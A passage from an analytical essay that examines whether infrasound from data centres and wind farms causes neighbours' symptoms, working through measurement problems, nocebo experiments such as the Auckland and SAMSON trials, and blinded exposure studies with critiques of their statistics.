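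Masley suspects that Jordan's baseline was the noise floor of his equipment, the signal a recorder produces even in silence. He says that dividing a real signal by a noise floor can give any number you like. This is a good reason to distrust the 25,000% figure, but it would not explain why the figure is so high. If the equipment's noise hid a background quieter than Jordan's baseline, the true ratio was even larger. Wind at the data centre, different recorder settings, or a baseline from an exceptionally still and remote place could have exaggerated the ratio.

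Jordan also says the rumble near xAI is strong enough to shake the frame of a house. Masley objects that Jordan gives no measurements and that nobody has accused the site of this, but the residents suing in southern Memphis do allege vibration they can feel. A vibration sensor fixed to a wall or floor would test the claim more directly than a microphone outside.

Jordan says in his reply that infrasound is hard to measure because even a research-grade microphone loses sensitivity steeply below about 5 hertz. He says a true 100 decibels might register as 84 at 4.5 hertz and 79 at 4 hertz, and that the loss varies with temperature and sound level, so he would have to recalibrate every time. Acceptable equipment would cost five figures, he says, and he calls this "a logistical problem, not evidence of pseudoscience".

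He is right that a measurement can be difficult without being bogus. If he did not correct for the fall-off, his recordings would understate the lowest frequencies. But he has made filters to correct for it, and by his own figures, a correction at 4 hertz would raise both the sound and the microphone's noise by 21 decibels. He gives no calibrated levels for either site.

Jordan also overstates how hard it is to measure infrasound. Suitable instruments exist, though a YouTuber can't easily afford them. More than 30 years ago, Watanabe and Møller checked the sound in their chamber down to 0.05 hertz, and Finnish researchers have made long-term infrasound recordings near wind farms.

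Masley doesn't give readings from Southaven or Granbury either. He says infrasound from data centres is typically 50 to 75 dBG at residential distances. The average hearing threshold is about 96 dBG, and Pawlaczyk-Łuszczyńska and colleagues describe 86 dBG as a level that 90 to 95 per cent of people cannot hear. If Masley's range is right, almost nobody would hear the infrasound. But his range is general, and the machines and distances in Southaven and Granbury may be unusual.

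### What an adequate measurement would include

The City of Linn Valley's guide recommends much of what these cases suggest is necessary. For a complaint about a hum or infrasound, an investigator should:

- Use a microphone and recorder that work at the frequencies in question, and calibrate them. Their own noise should be well below the level that a sensitive person could hear.
- Report dBA, dBC and unweighted levels, along with the level in each narrow frequency band. Infrasound also needs a dBG figure.
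- Measure in the room where the person has symptoms, and outdoors at the same time. Continue over several days and nights, keeping short-interval readings as well as averages.
- Record the wind and other weather, and get the operator's log of which machines were running.
- Compare the results with readings from before construction or, if there are none, from a similar neighbourhood without a data centre. Nelson also proposes measuring close to the equipment, and in front and back gardens so that the house blocks the data centre from one of the meters.

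The resident can help by noting when the hum is audible, without seeing the readings. Møller and Pedersen describe a Japanese study in which researchers recorded the sound under bridges and beside cooling towers while people indicated when they could hear it. The resulting thresholds were close to those from laboratories. If the resident's notes matched the sound level, that would be good evidence that the person was hearing something real, though not that it was causing their headaches.

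A null reading counts as evidence only if the instrument could have detected the suspected exposure. Suppose a neighbour blames infrasound at 10 hertz and 90 decibels, on a street where the background is 40 dBA. A dBA meter will read 40 with or without the infrasound. The likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the reading is under one explanation than the other) is therefore about 1, and the reading should not change anyone's mind. If a calibrated infrasound recorder would miss that sound only one time in ten, finding nothing is almost ten times as probable when the sound is absent as when it is present.

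The same rule applies to a company's tests of its own product and to its statistics on chatbot users, since either can miss a harm the company did not look for. At Southaven, a reading of 45 dBA at Haley's fence would be no evidence against infrasound. A calibrated reading of 60 dBG in his bedroom, on a night when he felt the "pressure", would be strong evidence that he was not feeling audible infrasound.

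## Can expectation alone produce the symptoms?

Suppose an investigator finds almost no infrasound in the bedroom of someone who feels ill there. Expectation is a plausible explanation only if it can produce symptoms on its own. Experiments show that it can, at least for mild symptoms that last a few minutes. A year-long drug trial also found a large nocebo effect in people whose symptoms had been bad enough to make them stop taking their medicine.

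### The Auckland experiment

Crichton, Dodd and colleagues (2013), in *Can Expectations Produce Symptoms From Infrasound Associated With Wind Turbines?*, randomly assigned 54 university students in Auckland to watch one of two videos, each just under six minutes long. Some saw television footage of people describing illnesses they blamed on a nearby wind farm. The others saw experts explaining that wind-farm infrasound would not cause symptoms.

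Each student then spent two ten-minute sessions in a listening room. In one session a loudspeaker played infrasound at 5 hertz and 40 decibels, and in the other it was silent. The researchers told the students that infrasound was playing both times, and the experimenter did not know which session was silent. Before and during each session, the students rated 24 symptoms, such as headache, nausea and sore joints, from 0 to 6.

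The table gives the average change in the number of symptoms each student reported.

| | Reassuring video | Alarming video |
|---|---|---|
| Silent loudspeaker | 0.3 fewer | 1.8 more |
| Infrasound | 0.3 fewer | 2.3 more |

Students who had seen the alarming video developed about two more symptoms, whether or not they were exposed to infrasound. The other students' symptoms hardly changed. Chance could explain the difference between infrasound and silence, but not the difference between the two groups of students. Infrasound also had no detectable effect on heart rate or blood pressure.

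The reassuring video did not reduce students' average concern about turbine noise, which was about 37 out of 100 beforehand and 38 afterwards. The alarming video raised the other group's average from 44 to 73.

The symptoms were mild. The Acoustic Ecology Institute, a group that follows disputes over wind-farm noise, reports in *Do negative expectations cause wind turbine health effects?* that the average rating per symptom rose only from about 1.7 to about 2 on the scale from 0 to 6. Some wind-farm neighbours, by contrast, describe symptoms they cannot live with. The institute adds that a few students may have reacted much more strongly than the average, and that people who spend months reading about the danger might react more than students who watched one short video. This experiment can't test either possibility.

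### Why it barely tests infrasound

The students' infrasound was 40 decibels at 5 hertz. An average person needs about 108 decibels to hear that frequency, which is about 2,500 times the sound pressure. The Acoustic Ecology Institute says turbine sound at 5 hertz is 65 to 70 decibels outside typical homes, and that 40 decibels could itself count as a sham exposure.

*The effects of 3 days of simulated wind farm infrasound* (Grunstein, Marshall and colleagues, 2017), a trial protocol, cites a peak of 89.5 decibels at one American wind farm and sets the level for its own blinded trial at 90. Peak levels are higher than averages, so the comparison with 40 is rough, but a gap of about 50 decibels is very large.

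The Auckland researchers therefore came close to comparing one sham with another. Their finding about expectation still holds, because the alarmed students felt worse when nothing was playing. But their statement that the equal rise confirms that infrasound "did not contribute" is too broad, because they showed this, at most, for ten minutes of extremely weak infrasound.

Crichton and colleagues also suggest that if expectation causes the complaints, building turbines further from homes may do little to reduce them. But their students heard no turbine noise, so the experiment gives no reason to doubt that distance, which makes audible noise quieter, would help people whom the noise keeps awake.

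### Crossing exposure with expectation

The table above shows a two-by-two design, in which researchers vary exposure and expectation separately. Drug researchers call their version the balanced placebo design. Some people get the drug and others a placebo, and within each group the researchers tell some people they are getting the drug and others that they are not.

In an invented example, four groups of 100 people sit near a loudspeaker, and researchers count how many in each group get a headache.

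| | Told the speaker is off | Told it is playing harmful infrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker off | 10 | 30 |
| Speaker on | 15 | 50 |

*A novel provocation protocol to identify nocebo effects in clinical practice* (Coenen, Hartmann and Büttner, 2026) explains which groups to compare. The effect of the sound alone is the difference between the two groups who think the speaker is off: 15 − 10 = 5 extra headaches. The effect of expectation alone is the difference between the two groups who sit in silence: 30 − 10 = 20 extra headaches.

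If the two effects added up, the group with both would have 10 + 5 + 20 = 35 headaches, but it has 50. The other 15 are the interaction, meaning headaches that occur only when the sound and the fear are both present. Perhaps the speaker causes a faint pressure in the ears, which people ignore unless someone has told them it is dangerous.

An interaction makes it impossible to divide the headaches into "real" and "nocebo". Removing the fear would cut the last group's headaches by 35, from 50 to 15, and switching off the sound would cut them by 20, from 50 to 30. These add up to 55, although only 40 of the headaches are above the ordinary rate of 10. The 15 interaction headaches are counted twice because either remedy would prevent them. If a data centre's neighbours were in this position, the operator and the people spreading alarm could each truthfully blame the other for some of the same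 headaches.

The example also shows why a nocebo effect doesn't rule out harm from the exposure itself. A researcher who tested only the silent groups would see headaches rise from 10 to 30 and correctly conclude that fear can cause them. But those numbers would be the same even if switching on the speaker gave everyone a headache, because it was off in both groups.

In the Auckland results, infrasound alone added no symptoms, the alarming video alone added 2.1, and the interaction between them was half a symptom, which could easily be chance. But a rough calculation from the published spread of scores, treating each student's two changes as independent, gives a margin of error of about two symptoms either way for infrasound's effect on the alarmed students. So even at 40 decibels, the experiment could have missed an effect of infrasound as large as the video's.

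Ordinary placebo-controlled trials assume that a treatment has the same effect whether or not people believe they are getting it. According to *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses*, if that assumption is false, subtracting the placebo result will give the wrong estimate of the treatment's effect. In the invented example, the sound adds 5 headaches among people who think it is off and 20 among people who fear it. Blinded tests of stronger infrasound should therefore include people who are worried about it.

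The design has an ethical drawback. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* points out that researchers have to deceive the people in two of the four groups.

### How a warning could become a symptom

A warning, often with a list of symptoms, makes people anxious and attentive to their bodies, so they notice ordinary sensations and blame the exposure for them. In their 2014 review, Crichton and colleagues add that the sight or sound of a wind turbine alone may eventually trigger the symptoms, because it reminds worried people of the danger.

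People have plenty of ordinary sensations to notice. *Health complaints and wind turbines* (Crichton and Petrie, 2015) cites a population survey in which the median was five symptoms in a week and only about one person in ten had none. The Auckland students were healthy but reported more than six of the 24 symptoms before the loudspeaker session began.

There is also some evidence that people tend to develop the particular symptoms they are told to expect. Crichton and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told people that a harmless substance might be a toxin that causes headache, nausea, itchy skin and drowsiness, then had them inhale it. The participants' symptoms increased, particularly the ones they had been told about. Watching someone else show those symptoms increased them further.

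The Auckland results support this step less well than the researchers suggest. During infrasound, the alarmed students gained an average of 1.2 symptoms that people usually blame on infrasound and 1.2 others, such as back pain. In the silent session, they gained 1.3 and 0.6 respectively. The video seems to have made them notice their bodies more in general, with at most a modestly greater effect on the expected complaints.

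A second experiment, reported in *The Power of Positive and Negative Expectations to Influence Reported Symptoms*, tested expectations in both directions. Crichton, Dodd and colleagues played 60 students a recording of audible wind-farm noise together with weak infrasound, at 9 hertz and about 50 decibels. Half had seen an alarming video. The other half had seen one about infrasound's supposed health benefits, which drew on claims made for infrasound therapy.

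The alarmed students went from an average of 5.2 symptoms to 7.2 in the first seven-minute session and 8.2 in the second. The others fell from 6.7 to 5.2 and then to 4.2. The positive group happened to start higher, and unusually high scores tend to drift back towards the average, but that would bring the groups together and could not make them change places. The continuing rise in the alarmed group is what one would expect if noticing a symptom increases the worry that led to it. (The paper also says that 90 per cent of the positive group reported an improvement. Its own test statistic matches 60 per cent, so the symptom counts are the safer evidence.)

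This experiment had no silent session, so it can't show what the sound itself did. The students may also have been saying what the researchers seemed to want to hear. Crichton and colleagues admit that they cannot tell whether the alarmed students in their first experiment felt more symptoms or only reported more. The German study of phone masts and sleep helps here because it included objective measurements.

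If a belief keeps the symptoms going, replacing the belief should relieve them. Crichton and Petrie tested this on 66 volunteers aged 17 to 70. All of them watched an alarming video, listened to wind-farm sound for 14 minutes and reported more symptoms. Half then watched an explanation of the nocebo effect, and in a second session their symptoms returned to their original level. The other half were shown theories about how infrasound might disturb the inner ear, and their symptoms stayed high.

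The explanatory video also told people that infrasound at wind-farm levels was harmless. Crichton and Petrie think simple reassurance would not have worked, but they did not test reassurance alone. None of their volunteers had spent years believing that a wind farm was making them ill. Petrie took part in all three experiments and had given expert evidence in New Zealand and Canada on the psychology of wind-farm complaints, so it would be good for other teams to repeat them.

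### People who already had complaints

*Symptom Presentation in Idiopathic Environmental Intolerance With Attribution to Electromagnetic Fields* reanalyses two experiments on people who believe that electromagnetic fields make them ill. Participants reported more symptoms when they thought a phone mast was on than when they thought it was off, regardless of whether it was actually on. This fits a nocebo effect, but the symptoms could also have led to the belief, since someone with a headache might conclude that the mast was on.

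Coenen and his colleagues in Bonn avoided this difficulty by controlling what their patient believed. The patient, a 39-year-old man, said that a sip of beer, or alcohol on his skin, gave him headaches, fatigue and poor concentration for days. In five sessions, the doctors put a little water or alcohol on the back of his knee. He had agreed beforehand that they might mislead him about which it was.

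The patient's average symptom score for water was 1.3 out of 10 when he knew it was water and 4.1 when the doctors falsely told him it was alcohol. When he did not know what he was getting, he scored 2.6 for water and 2.8 for alcohol. Expectation mattered far more than alcohol in those sessions. He scored highest, 5.3, when he knew he was getting alcohol. That might reflect an interaction between expectation and alcohol, or just the order of the sessions, since the doctors always gave water first. Coenen and colleagues treat the result as a demonstration of the method in one patient.

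The best evidence comes from SAMSON, a British trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins. Wood, Howard and Finegold (2020) first reported it in *N-of-1 Trial of a Statin, Placebo, or No Treatment*, and Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) gave the full results in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*. All 60 patients had stopped taking statins because of side effects, most often aching muscles, that began within two weeks of starting them. Each patient received 12 bottles, one per month in random order. Four held a statin, four held identical placebo tablets and four were empty. The patients scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a phone every day.

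The average was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The researchers divided the increase on placebo by the increase on the statin:

(15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

About 90 per cent of the extra symptoms that patients had on statin tablets also occurred on placebo tablets. This figure is a share of the average symptom burden and doesn't mean that 90 per cent of patients had a nocebo effect. The remaining difference between statin and placebo was small enough to be due to chance.

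Without the empty bottles, equal scores on statin and placebo could have meant that the patients ached regardless of what they took. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, describes a larger trial in which 200 patients alternated between a statin and placebo. According to Howard and colleagues, the average scores on statin and placebo were also close in that trial, at 1.68 and 1.85 on a ten-point scale. But the trial had no comparable months without tablets, so it couldn't separate a nocebo effect from everyday aches.

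The SAMSON researchers had planned to calculate a ratio for each patient, but some patients felt no worse on statins than on nothing, so they had to divide by numbers near or below zero. This gave 2.2, with a margin of error from −62 to 67, which is too wide to be useful. On an independent statistician's advice, they pooled the patients before calculating the ratio, which gave the 90 per cent figure. Changing a main result after the fact is usually a warning sign, but here the three averages lead to the same conclusion without any ratio.

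The trial also does not rule out a real drug effect in a few people. Patients stopped early because of intolerable symptoms in 46 of 213 statin months and 38 of 221 placebo months, a difference that could be chance or a modest effect of the drug. Nobody took a statin while believing they were taking nothing, so the trial lacked one of the four groups in a two-by-two design.

### Feeling better away from the source

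When SAMSON patients stopped taking tablets, their symptoms fell by more than half within three days on 50 per cent of occasions after a statin and 60 per cent after a placebo. Doctors commonly treat relief on stopping a drug, followed by relapse on restarting it, as evidence that the drug caused the symptoms. Coenen and colleagues note that a nocebo reaction produces the same pattern, and that standard checklists for judging side effects have no question about what the patient expected.

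Neighbours of wind farms often say they feel better away from home. In the cases Grunstein and colleagues recount, people typically improved on holiday and became ill again when they returned. This would happen whether the turbines or fear of them caused the symptoms, so this pattern can't show which did. Stopping and restarting the turbines without the neighbours knowing would be much more informative.

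These experiments are a less reliable guide to severe or lasting illness. The Auckland sessions lasted minutes, and SAMSON included only people whose symptoms began within two weeks of starting a statin. The researchers mostly measured complaints such as aches, tiredness and dizziness. Their results are little help with Cheryl Shadden's hearing loss or the Granbury girl's seizures, and even less with a chatbot user's delusions.

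If a wind-farm neighbour's headaches began before she had heard or imagined that the turbines might make her ill, fear of infrasound did not start them. The Acoustic Ecology Institute says that most of the affected neighbours it has met were not worried at first. Developers had told them they would not hear the turbines, and many were pleased about the clean energy. But these are recollections from people the institute happened to meet, and later publicity may have made their symptoms worse.

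## Can infrasound affect people who do not know it is on?

The Auckland students became ill from a video, but the infrasound they were exposed to was so weak that the experiment barely tested its effects. A fair test needs infrasound about as strong as real machines produce, played to people who can't tell when it is on. Several teams have tried this, and most found no effect on health or sleep. A Canadian team reported signs of stress in 2026, and Jordan says his experiment produced strong discomfort.

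### Three days in a sleep laboratory

The most thorough test is the trial that Grunstein and colleagues set out in their protocol. Nathaniel Marshall led it at the Woolcock Institute, a medical research centre in Sydney, and his team published the results in 2023. They recruited 37 healthy adults who were more sensitive to noise than average. Each was to spend three 72-hour visits in a laboratory fitted out like a studio flat, with more than ten days between visits.

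On one visit, loudspeakers hidden behind a mesh played simulated wind-turbine infrasound at about 90 decibels peak. On another, the cones of the same loudspeakers moved just as much, but the engineers had wired them to cancel each other out, so they produced no infrasound. On the remaining visit, participants heard recordings of lorries, motorcycles and aircraft, with peaks of 70 decibels, mostly in the last three hours of the night. The traffic noise tested whether the laboratory could detect disturbed sleep.

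Only the engineers knew whether the infrasound was on, and they never met the participants. Marshall's team asked all the participants and staff whether they could tell, and nobody could.

The main measure was how long people lay awake after first falling asleep. Compared with the sham, traffic noise increased it by about 6 minutes a night (margin of error 1 to 11), while infrasound reduced it by 1.4 minutes (margin of error 6.6 fewer to 3.9 more). This infrasound is therefore unlikely to keep people like these awake for more than about four extra minutes a night, on average.

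The team compared infrasound with the sham on 62 measures, including headaches, nausea, dizziness, blood pressure and the stress hormone cortisol. Five differed, when chance alone would produce about three. During infrasound, people had slightly lower blood pressure and insulin, better well-being scores and more dreaming sleep, and one type of brain wave changed a little. Chance is a likelier explanation for these differences than a real benefit from infrasound.

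In the institute's press statement, Marshall says the trial showed "conclusively" that turbine infrasound doesn't cause these problems. That is too strong, and in the published paper his team calls for independent replication. They excluded people with severe insomnia, hearing loss or psychiatric illness. Traffic noise also didn't affect several of the secondary measures, so some of those may have been too insensitive to detect harm.

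Only seven participants were at all worried about wind-farm infrasound. The team had planned to check whether such people reacted differently, but dropped the idea after finding no overall effect on sleep. This isn't a good reason, because a reaction confined to seven people would hardly change the average. (Seven people would also have been too few to settle the matter.)

The simulated sound was strongest at 1.6 hertz and weakened towards 20 hertz, as wind turbine infrasound does. A cooling fan or a gas turbine may produce a different pattern, which gives some support to Jordan's argument that data centres need their own research. If a calibrated recorder found a strong 18-hertz tone in a Southaven bedroom, the Woolcock trial would provide little evidence about its effects.

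### People who already blame infrasound

A Finnish government project, reported in full in *Infrasound Does Not Explain Symptoms Related to Wind Turbines* (Maijala, Turunen and colleagues, 2020), tested the people most likely to react. According to VTT, the state research centre that took part, the team recorded sound for 308 days in two areas with large turbines. Indoor levels averaged between 67 and 75 decibels, mostly at frequencies below 2 hertz. The loudest ten minutes averaged 102 decibels, which would still be inaudible at such low frequencies.

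The researchers played the worst of these recordings, with and without the infrasound, to volunteers who had symptoms they blamed on wind-turbine infrasound and to volunteers who had none. Neither group could tell when the infrasound was present. According to Pawlaczyk-Łuszczyńska and colleagues, it did not affect the volunteers' heart rate, sweating or annoyance at the recordings, and those with symptoms were no more sensitive than the others. The researchers also recorded facial muscle activity and found no effect, according to Canadian Audiologist, a professional magazine.

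This is strong evidence against a quick reaction in people who believe they are sensitive. Many people who blame wind farms say their symptoms come on quickly. But the Woolcock researchers knew of no earlier blinded test of turbine infrasound longer than 23 minutes, so the Finnish volunteers had little time to develop slower symptoms. Keeping people with existing complaints in a laboratory for several nights would be a better test than either study, but neither team did this.

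Other results mostly agree. In *Does Stochastic and Modulated Wind Turbine Infrasound Affect Human Mental Performance*, Małecki, Pawlaczyk-Łuszczyńska and colleagues (2023) gave 129 students an attention test during background noise, artificial low-frequency noise or recorded turbine infrasound. The students' results did not differ significantly across the three conditions.

Researchers at Flinders University in Australia played infrasound to sleeping people and saw no response in their brain activity, according to RenewEconomy's *Wind farm noise and infrasound do not affect sleep, new studies say*. The chief investigator, Peter Catcheside, thought audible rumbling and thumping deserved more attention. These conference results had not yet been peer reviewed, but they are still useful because sleeping people aren't watching for symptoms.

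In the experiment with the longest exposure, participants kept a loudspeaker in their bedroom for 28 nights, and only some of the loudspeakers produced infrasound, according to the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback. The researchers found no significant change in self-reported health, sleep or mental abilities, but brain scans of the people exposed to infrasound showed less grey matter in some areas involved in movement and speech.

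The researchers could not connect the differences in the scans with any change in behaviour, and concluded that infrasound "does not affect healthy individuals on a global scale". Scans cover many areas of the brain, so a few differences could arise by chance. But this is the longest of these experiments and the only one to look for changes in the brain's structure, so somebody should repeat it.

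### The Canadian experiment

In *Infrasound exposure is linked to aversive responding, negative appraisal* (2026), Scatterty, VonStein and colleagues had 36 students at MacEwan University in Edmonton listen to about five minutes of either meditation music or horror-themed sound. For nine of the 18 students in each group, two hidden subwoofers also produced infrasound at about 18 hertz and 75 to 78 decibels for 4 minutes and 40 seconds.

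The experiment was careful in several ways. The computer assigned students to groups at random. The researcher learned whether to switch on the infrasound only after leaving the student, and had no more contact until the student had finished. The team measured the sound level in both rooms with suitable equipment. They also measured cortisol in saliva, which doesn't depend on what people choose to report.

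Afterwards the students guessed whether infrasound had been playing, and their guesses were not detectably better than chance (p = 0.24). A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. But with only 36 students, the result is weak evidence that they couldn't tell. Even if students could guess right 65 per cent of the time, an experiment this small would fail to detect it more than half the time.

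The level was also close to what people can hear. Interpolating between Watanabe and Møller's thresholds suggests that the average person can hear an 18 hertz tone at about 83 decibels. Hearing varies, so a few of the 18 exposed students might have heard something. Loudspeakers playing very low notes can also produce faint overtones, here at 36 and 54 hertz, where hearing is much more sensitive. A repeat of the experiment should measure those too.

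The rise in cortisol with infrasound (p = 0.022) attracts the most attention, but the p-value seems to come from the wrong comparison. Scatterty and colleagues report it for a rise from before to after in the infrasound group, with a test statistic of 192. The test ranks the students' changes by size and adds up the ranks of those that went in one direction. With 18 students, the ranks can add up to at most 171, so the infrasound group alone cannot produce 192.

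The numbers do fit a test on all 35 students who gave usable samples, including those who had no infrasound. Their ranks add up to 630, leaving 438 in the other direction. The effect size is then

(438 − 192) / 630 ≈ 0.39

which is the published value. The p-value also comes out at 0.022 if the test looks only for a rise, or 0.044 if it allows for a change either way. So the figure probably shows that cortisol rose among the students as a whole. It doesn't show that infrasound raised it.

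A better comparison in the same paper gives p = 0.045 for a difference in cortisol between students with and without infrasound, but it is unclear whether their cortisol changed by different amounts or was just at different levels. The effect of infrasound was significant after adjusting for four of the students' ratings of their mood, but not for the others. Infrasound may affect cortisol, but the evidence is thin.

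The students gave 46 ratings altogether, and the table lists those that differed significantly with infrasound.

| What students rated | Number of ratings | Significant differences with infrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings after the music | 20 | Less interested (p = 0.044) |
| Feelings during the music | 12 | More irritable (p = 0.049) |
| The music itself | 14 | Sadder (p = 0.002), less interesting (p = 0.047) |

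With 46 ratings, chance alone would produce about two significant differences, and the students' ratings showed four. All four were in an unpleasant direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, although feeling less interested and finding the music less interesting are nearly the same complaint. The result for sadness is the strongest, but if infrasound did nothing and the ratings were independent, there would still be about a one-in-ten chance of at least one p-value that low.

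Scores that combined the ratings into overall good and bad mood did not differ significantly. Scatterty and colleagues reasonably describe the individual ratings as "descriptive signals rather than confirmatory findings". But their conclusion that infrasound can be an irritant depends heavily on those ratings and on the cortisol result.

Marshall's team had found no increase in cortisol or irritability after three days of infrasound. That doesn't refute the Canadian result, because Marshall's simulated turbine sound was probably much weaker at 18 hertz than the sound in the Canadian study. His team also measured cortisol in morning blood samples, and nearly a third of those were missing.

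The Canadian tone was about 85 dBG on the G-weighted scale, at least 10 decibels above the range Masley gives for data centres at residential distances. But Scatterty and colleagues say ventilation and other machinery often produces 70 to 80 decibels within 100 metres, so some neighbours might live with a level similar to the tone's.

Scatterty and colleagues ask other researchers to repeat the experiment with larger and more varied samples. Those researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, such as the change in cortisol. Small experiments that find a statistically significant effect tend to overestimate its size. If the true effect on cortisol were half the reported size, a new experiment would need about 125 students with infrasound and 125 without.

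### Jordan's haunted painting

Jordan tested infrasound at a synthesiser convention, and Masley quotes his description from the video. Jordan took people into an enclosed room, where they looked at a painting of an owl and listened to a recording for three minutes. He told them that the painting and the recording were haunted, making up a new version of the story as he went along. For some of them, a large subwoofer also played infrasound. The participants then rated about a dozen symptoms from 0 to 10.

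More than 100 people took part, and Jordan kept the results of 74. Average nausea was 1.2 with infrasound and 0.9 without. Average discomfort was 4.8 with infrasound and 1.2 without.

The difference in nausea, about 0.3 points, means very little. If each group had 37 people and scores typically varied by two points between people, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.9, three times what Jordan found. Calling Jordan's difference a 33 per cent increase makes it sound much larger, though Jordan does warn viewers not to imagine a third of the room feeling sick.

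The 3.6-point gap in discomfort is far too large to be due to chance, so Masley is wrong that the results "reduce to random statistical noise". The ghost story did prime people to feel strange, as he also objects, but both groups heard a story, so the story alone can't explain a difference between them. It may have made people react more strongly to the infrasound. To test this, Jordan would have needed some participants who heard no story.

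A better objection is that people could probably feel the subwoofer. Jordan put a camera stabiliser on the floor while it was running and called the result "kind of scary". Someone who has just heard that a room is haunted and then feels the floor tremble has good reason to be uneasy. The control group heard the same kind of story but felt no trembling.

Jordan ran the sessions himself and was only partly blinded. He says that he "often didn't know" whether the infrasound was on, unless he saw something like water vibrating in a bottle. He excluded people when he did know, along with anyone who missed a question, reported a vibration or "seemed suspicious". Nearly everyone who felt a vibration would have been in the infrasound group, so these exclusions probably affected that group more. They might also have removed sceptics in the infrasound group who noticed the subwoofer and became suspicious,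 while keeping sceptics in the control group, who had nothing to notice.

Even so, the exclusions probably didn't create the whole gap. Assume again that Jordan kept 37 people in each group and removed 26 others. If all 26 came from the infrasound group and had scored zero for discomfort, putting them back would lower that group's average from 4.8 to 2.8, still more than twice the control group's average. A vibration that people could feel, combined with a frightening story, is the more likely explanation.

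Jordan's reply to Masley does not defend the design of the experiment. Jordan could improve the design by isolating the subwoofer from the floor, having someone else operate it out of sight, and keeping every participant in the results. He should also ask each participant to guess whether the subwoofer was on.

Masley describes a more controlled haunted-room experiment at Goldsmiths, a college in London, in which 79 people each spent 50 minutes alone in a specially built room. Researchers exposed them to infrasound, electromagnetic fields, both or neither, and told everyone to expect unusual sensations. Jordan cites averages of 5.2 with infrasound and 3.7 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants' suggestibility predicted their experiences better than their exposure did.

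Jordan says he aimed for 25 to 30 per cent of the amplitude he had recorded near data centres. If he hit that target, neighbours of those sites would feel vibration too, as the Memphis residents in the separate Tennessee lawsuit say they do. His experiment would then be some evidence that vibration people can feel is unpleasant, which hardly anyone disputes, but it would not show that people react to infrasound they can't detect.

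### How could it harm anyone?

The best-known proposal for how undetected infrasound could affect the body comes from a 2010 review by Salt and Hullar. The inner ear has two kinds of sensory cell. Inner hair cells provide most of our hearing and respond poorly to infrasound. Outer hair cells mainly amplify sound, and Salt and Hullar argued that infrasound can stimulate them at levels too low for a person to hear.

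Marks, Toelle and colleagues (2021) take this idea seriously in *Assessing the health effects of one month of simulated wind farm infrasound*, a protocol for another Woolcock trial. They explain that nerve fibres from the outer hair cells play no part in conscious hearing, so a signal could reach the brain without the person hearing anything. They also cite animal experiments in which one or two minutes of moderate to intense low-frequency sound caused fluid to build up in the inner ear. A similar build-up in people is associated with dizziness. But they note that there is no evidence yet that infrasound has these effects on health.

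There is also dispute over whether infrasound levels in people's homes are high enough to stimulate the outer hair cells. *Wind Turbines and Human Health*, a 2014 review, quotes Massachusetts officials on a house near a turbine, where two investigators had felt ill. The officials said the levels indoors were far below any known to produce a physical response in humans, including in these cells. Pawlaczyk-Łuszczyńska and colleagues point out that heartbeat and breathing already cause stronger infrasound in the inner ear than wind farms do. This is a good argument about frequencies near the rhythm of a heartbeat, but a weaker one about an 18-hertz tone.

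Scatterty and colleagues suggest the balance organs instead. Fish detect infrasound with otoliths, small structures in the ear that sense movement, and zebrafish avoid sound at 15 hertz. Humans also have otoliths, but Marks and colleagues report that even high levels of infrasound do not activate the balance organs in humans, monkeys or guinea pigs, so fish are probably a poor guide to how infrasound affects people.

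There may be exceptions. Some people have an abnormal opening in the bone around the inner ear, which makes their balance organs more sensitive to sound. Marks and colleagues think infrasound could plausibly affect them, and perhaps people with certain kinds of migraine. Marshall's team accepted only people with normal hearing tests, so they may have excluded some of those most likely to react. A doctor who sees a neighbour with vertigo could look for these conditions, which need treatment whether or not infrasound makes them worse.

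Jordan relies on another study to argue that infrasound weakens the heart. According to Masley, researchers in Mainz took pieces of heart muscle from surgical patients, held them in tweezers and made them contract with electric pulses. After an hour of 16-hertz sound at up to 120 decibels, the muscle contracted less strongly. Two published responses criticised the experiment, one on the grounds that the loudspeaker had moved so much air that it shook the tips of the tweezers, which an ordinary sound wave at that level would not do.

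If so, the experiment tested the effects of shaking. Even if the critics were wrong, we could learn little from it about inaudible infrasound. By Watanabe and Møller's thresholds, an average person could hear a 16-hertz tone at about 88 decibels, and the weakest sound in the experiment was 100 decibels. Neighbours exposed to that level would usually notice something.

Masley also repeats the critics' argument that a single breaststroke exposes a swimmer's chest to as much pressure over time as the whole experiment. This is a weaker reason to set the study aside than the tweezers, because one slow push may affect muscle differently from an hour of rapid vibration.

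### Months of exposure

The Woolcock Institute planned a longer trial, which would have been closer to the experience of people who live beside a data centre for years. *Assessing the health effects of six months of simulated wind farm infrasound* (2019), an entry in the Australian and New Zealand trial register (ANZCTR), describes loudspeakers that would run continuously in participants' bedrooms, half producing infrasound at 93 decibels peak and half producing nothing. The researchers stopped the trial early because they could not recruit enough participants, and they planned no analysis.

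The researchers then shortened the exposure to one month. They last updated the trial's registry entry, ANZCTR's *Assessing the health effects of one month of simulated wind farm infrasound* (2019), in January 2022. The entry still listed the trial as recruiting then, and it contains no results. It gives the level as 93 decibels, while the later protocol from Marks and colleagues gives 85. An Australian group that campaigns on wind-farm noise had asked for tests lasting about six weeks, so even a completed trial might not have satisfied the group.

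Rare reactions are also hard to rule out. None of the 36 people exposed to infrasound in the 72-hour trial developed the illness that people attribute to wind turbines. But if 8 per cent of people like them were susceptible, a sample of 36 would still contain no cases about one time in 20. Eight per cent of the roughly 10,000 people in the proposed Southaven class would be about 800. There is no evidence that nearly that many are susceptible, but this trial alone can't rule it out.

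Laboratory studies also leave out people's houses, the weather and the social situation, as Müller and Gaßner point out. Researchers do this deliberately to test infrasound by itself, but the studies would therefore miss indirect effects such as rattling windows.

The relevance of the trials to a complaint therefore depends on what the person reports. If a neighbour feels sick within an hour of coming home and recovers soon after leaving, and infrasound in the house is well below the levels tested in the trials, inaudible infrasound is a poor explanation. An investigator should look harder at audible noise, fumes and expectation. If the neighbour instead reports that her health declined slowly over a year, the blinded trials provide much weaker evidence either way, because none of them lasted nearly that long.

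## Do complaints follow the exposure or the publicity?

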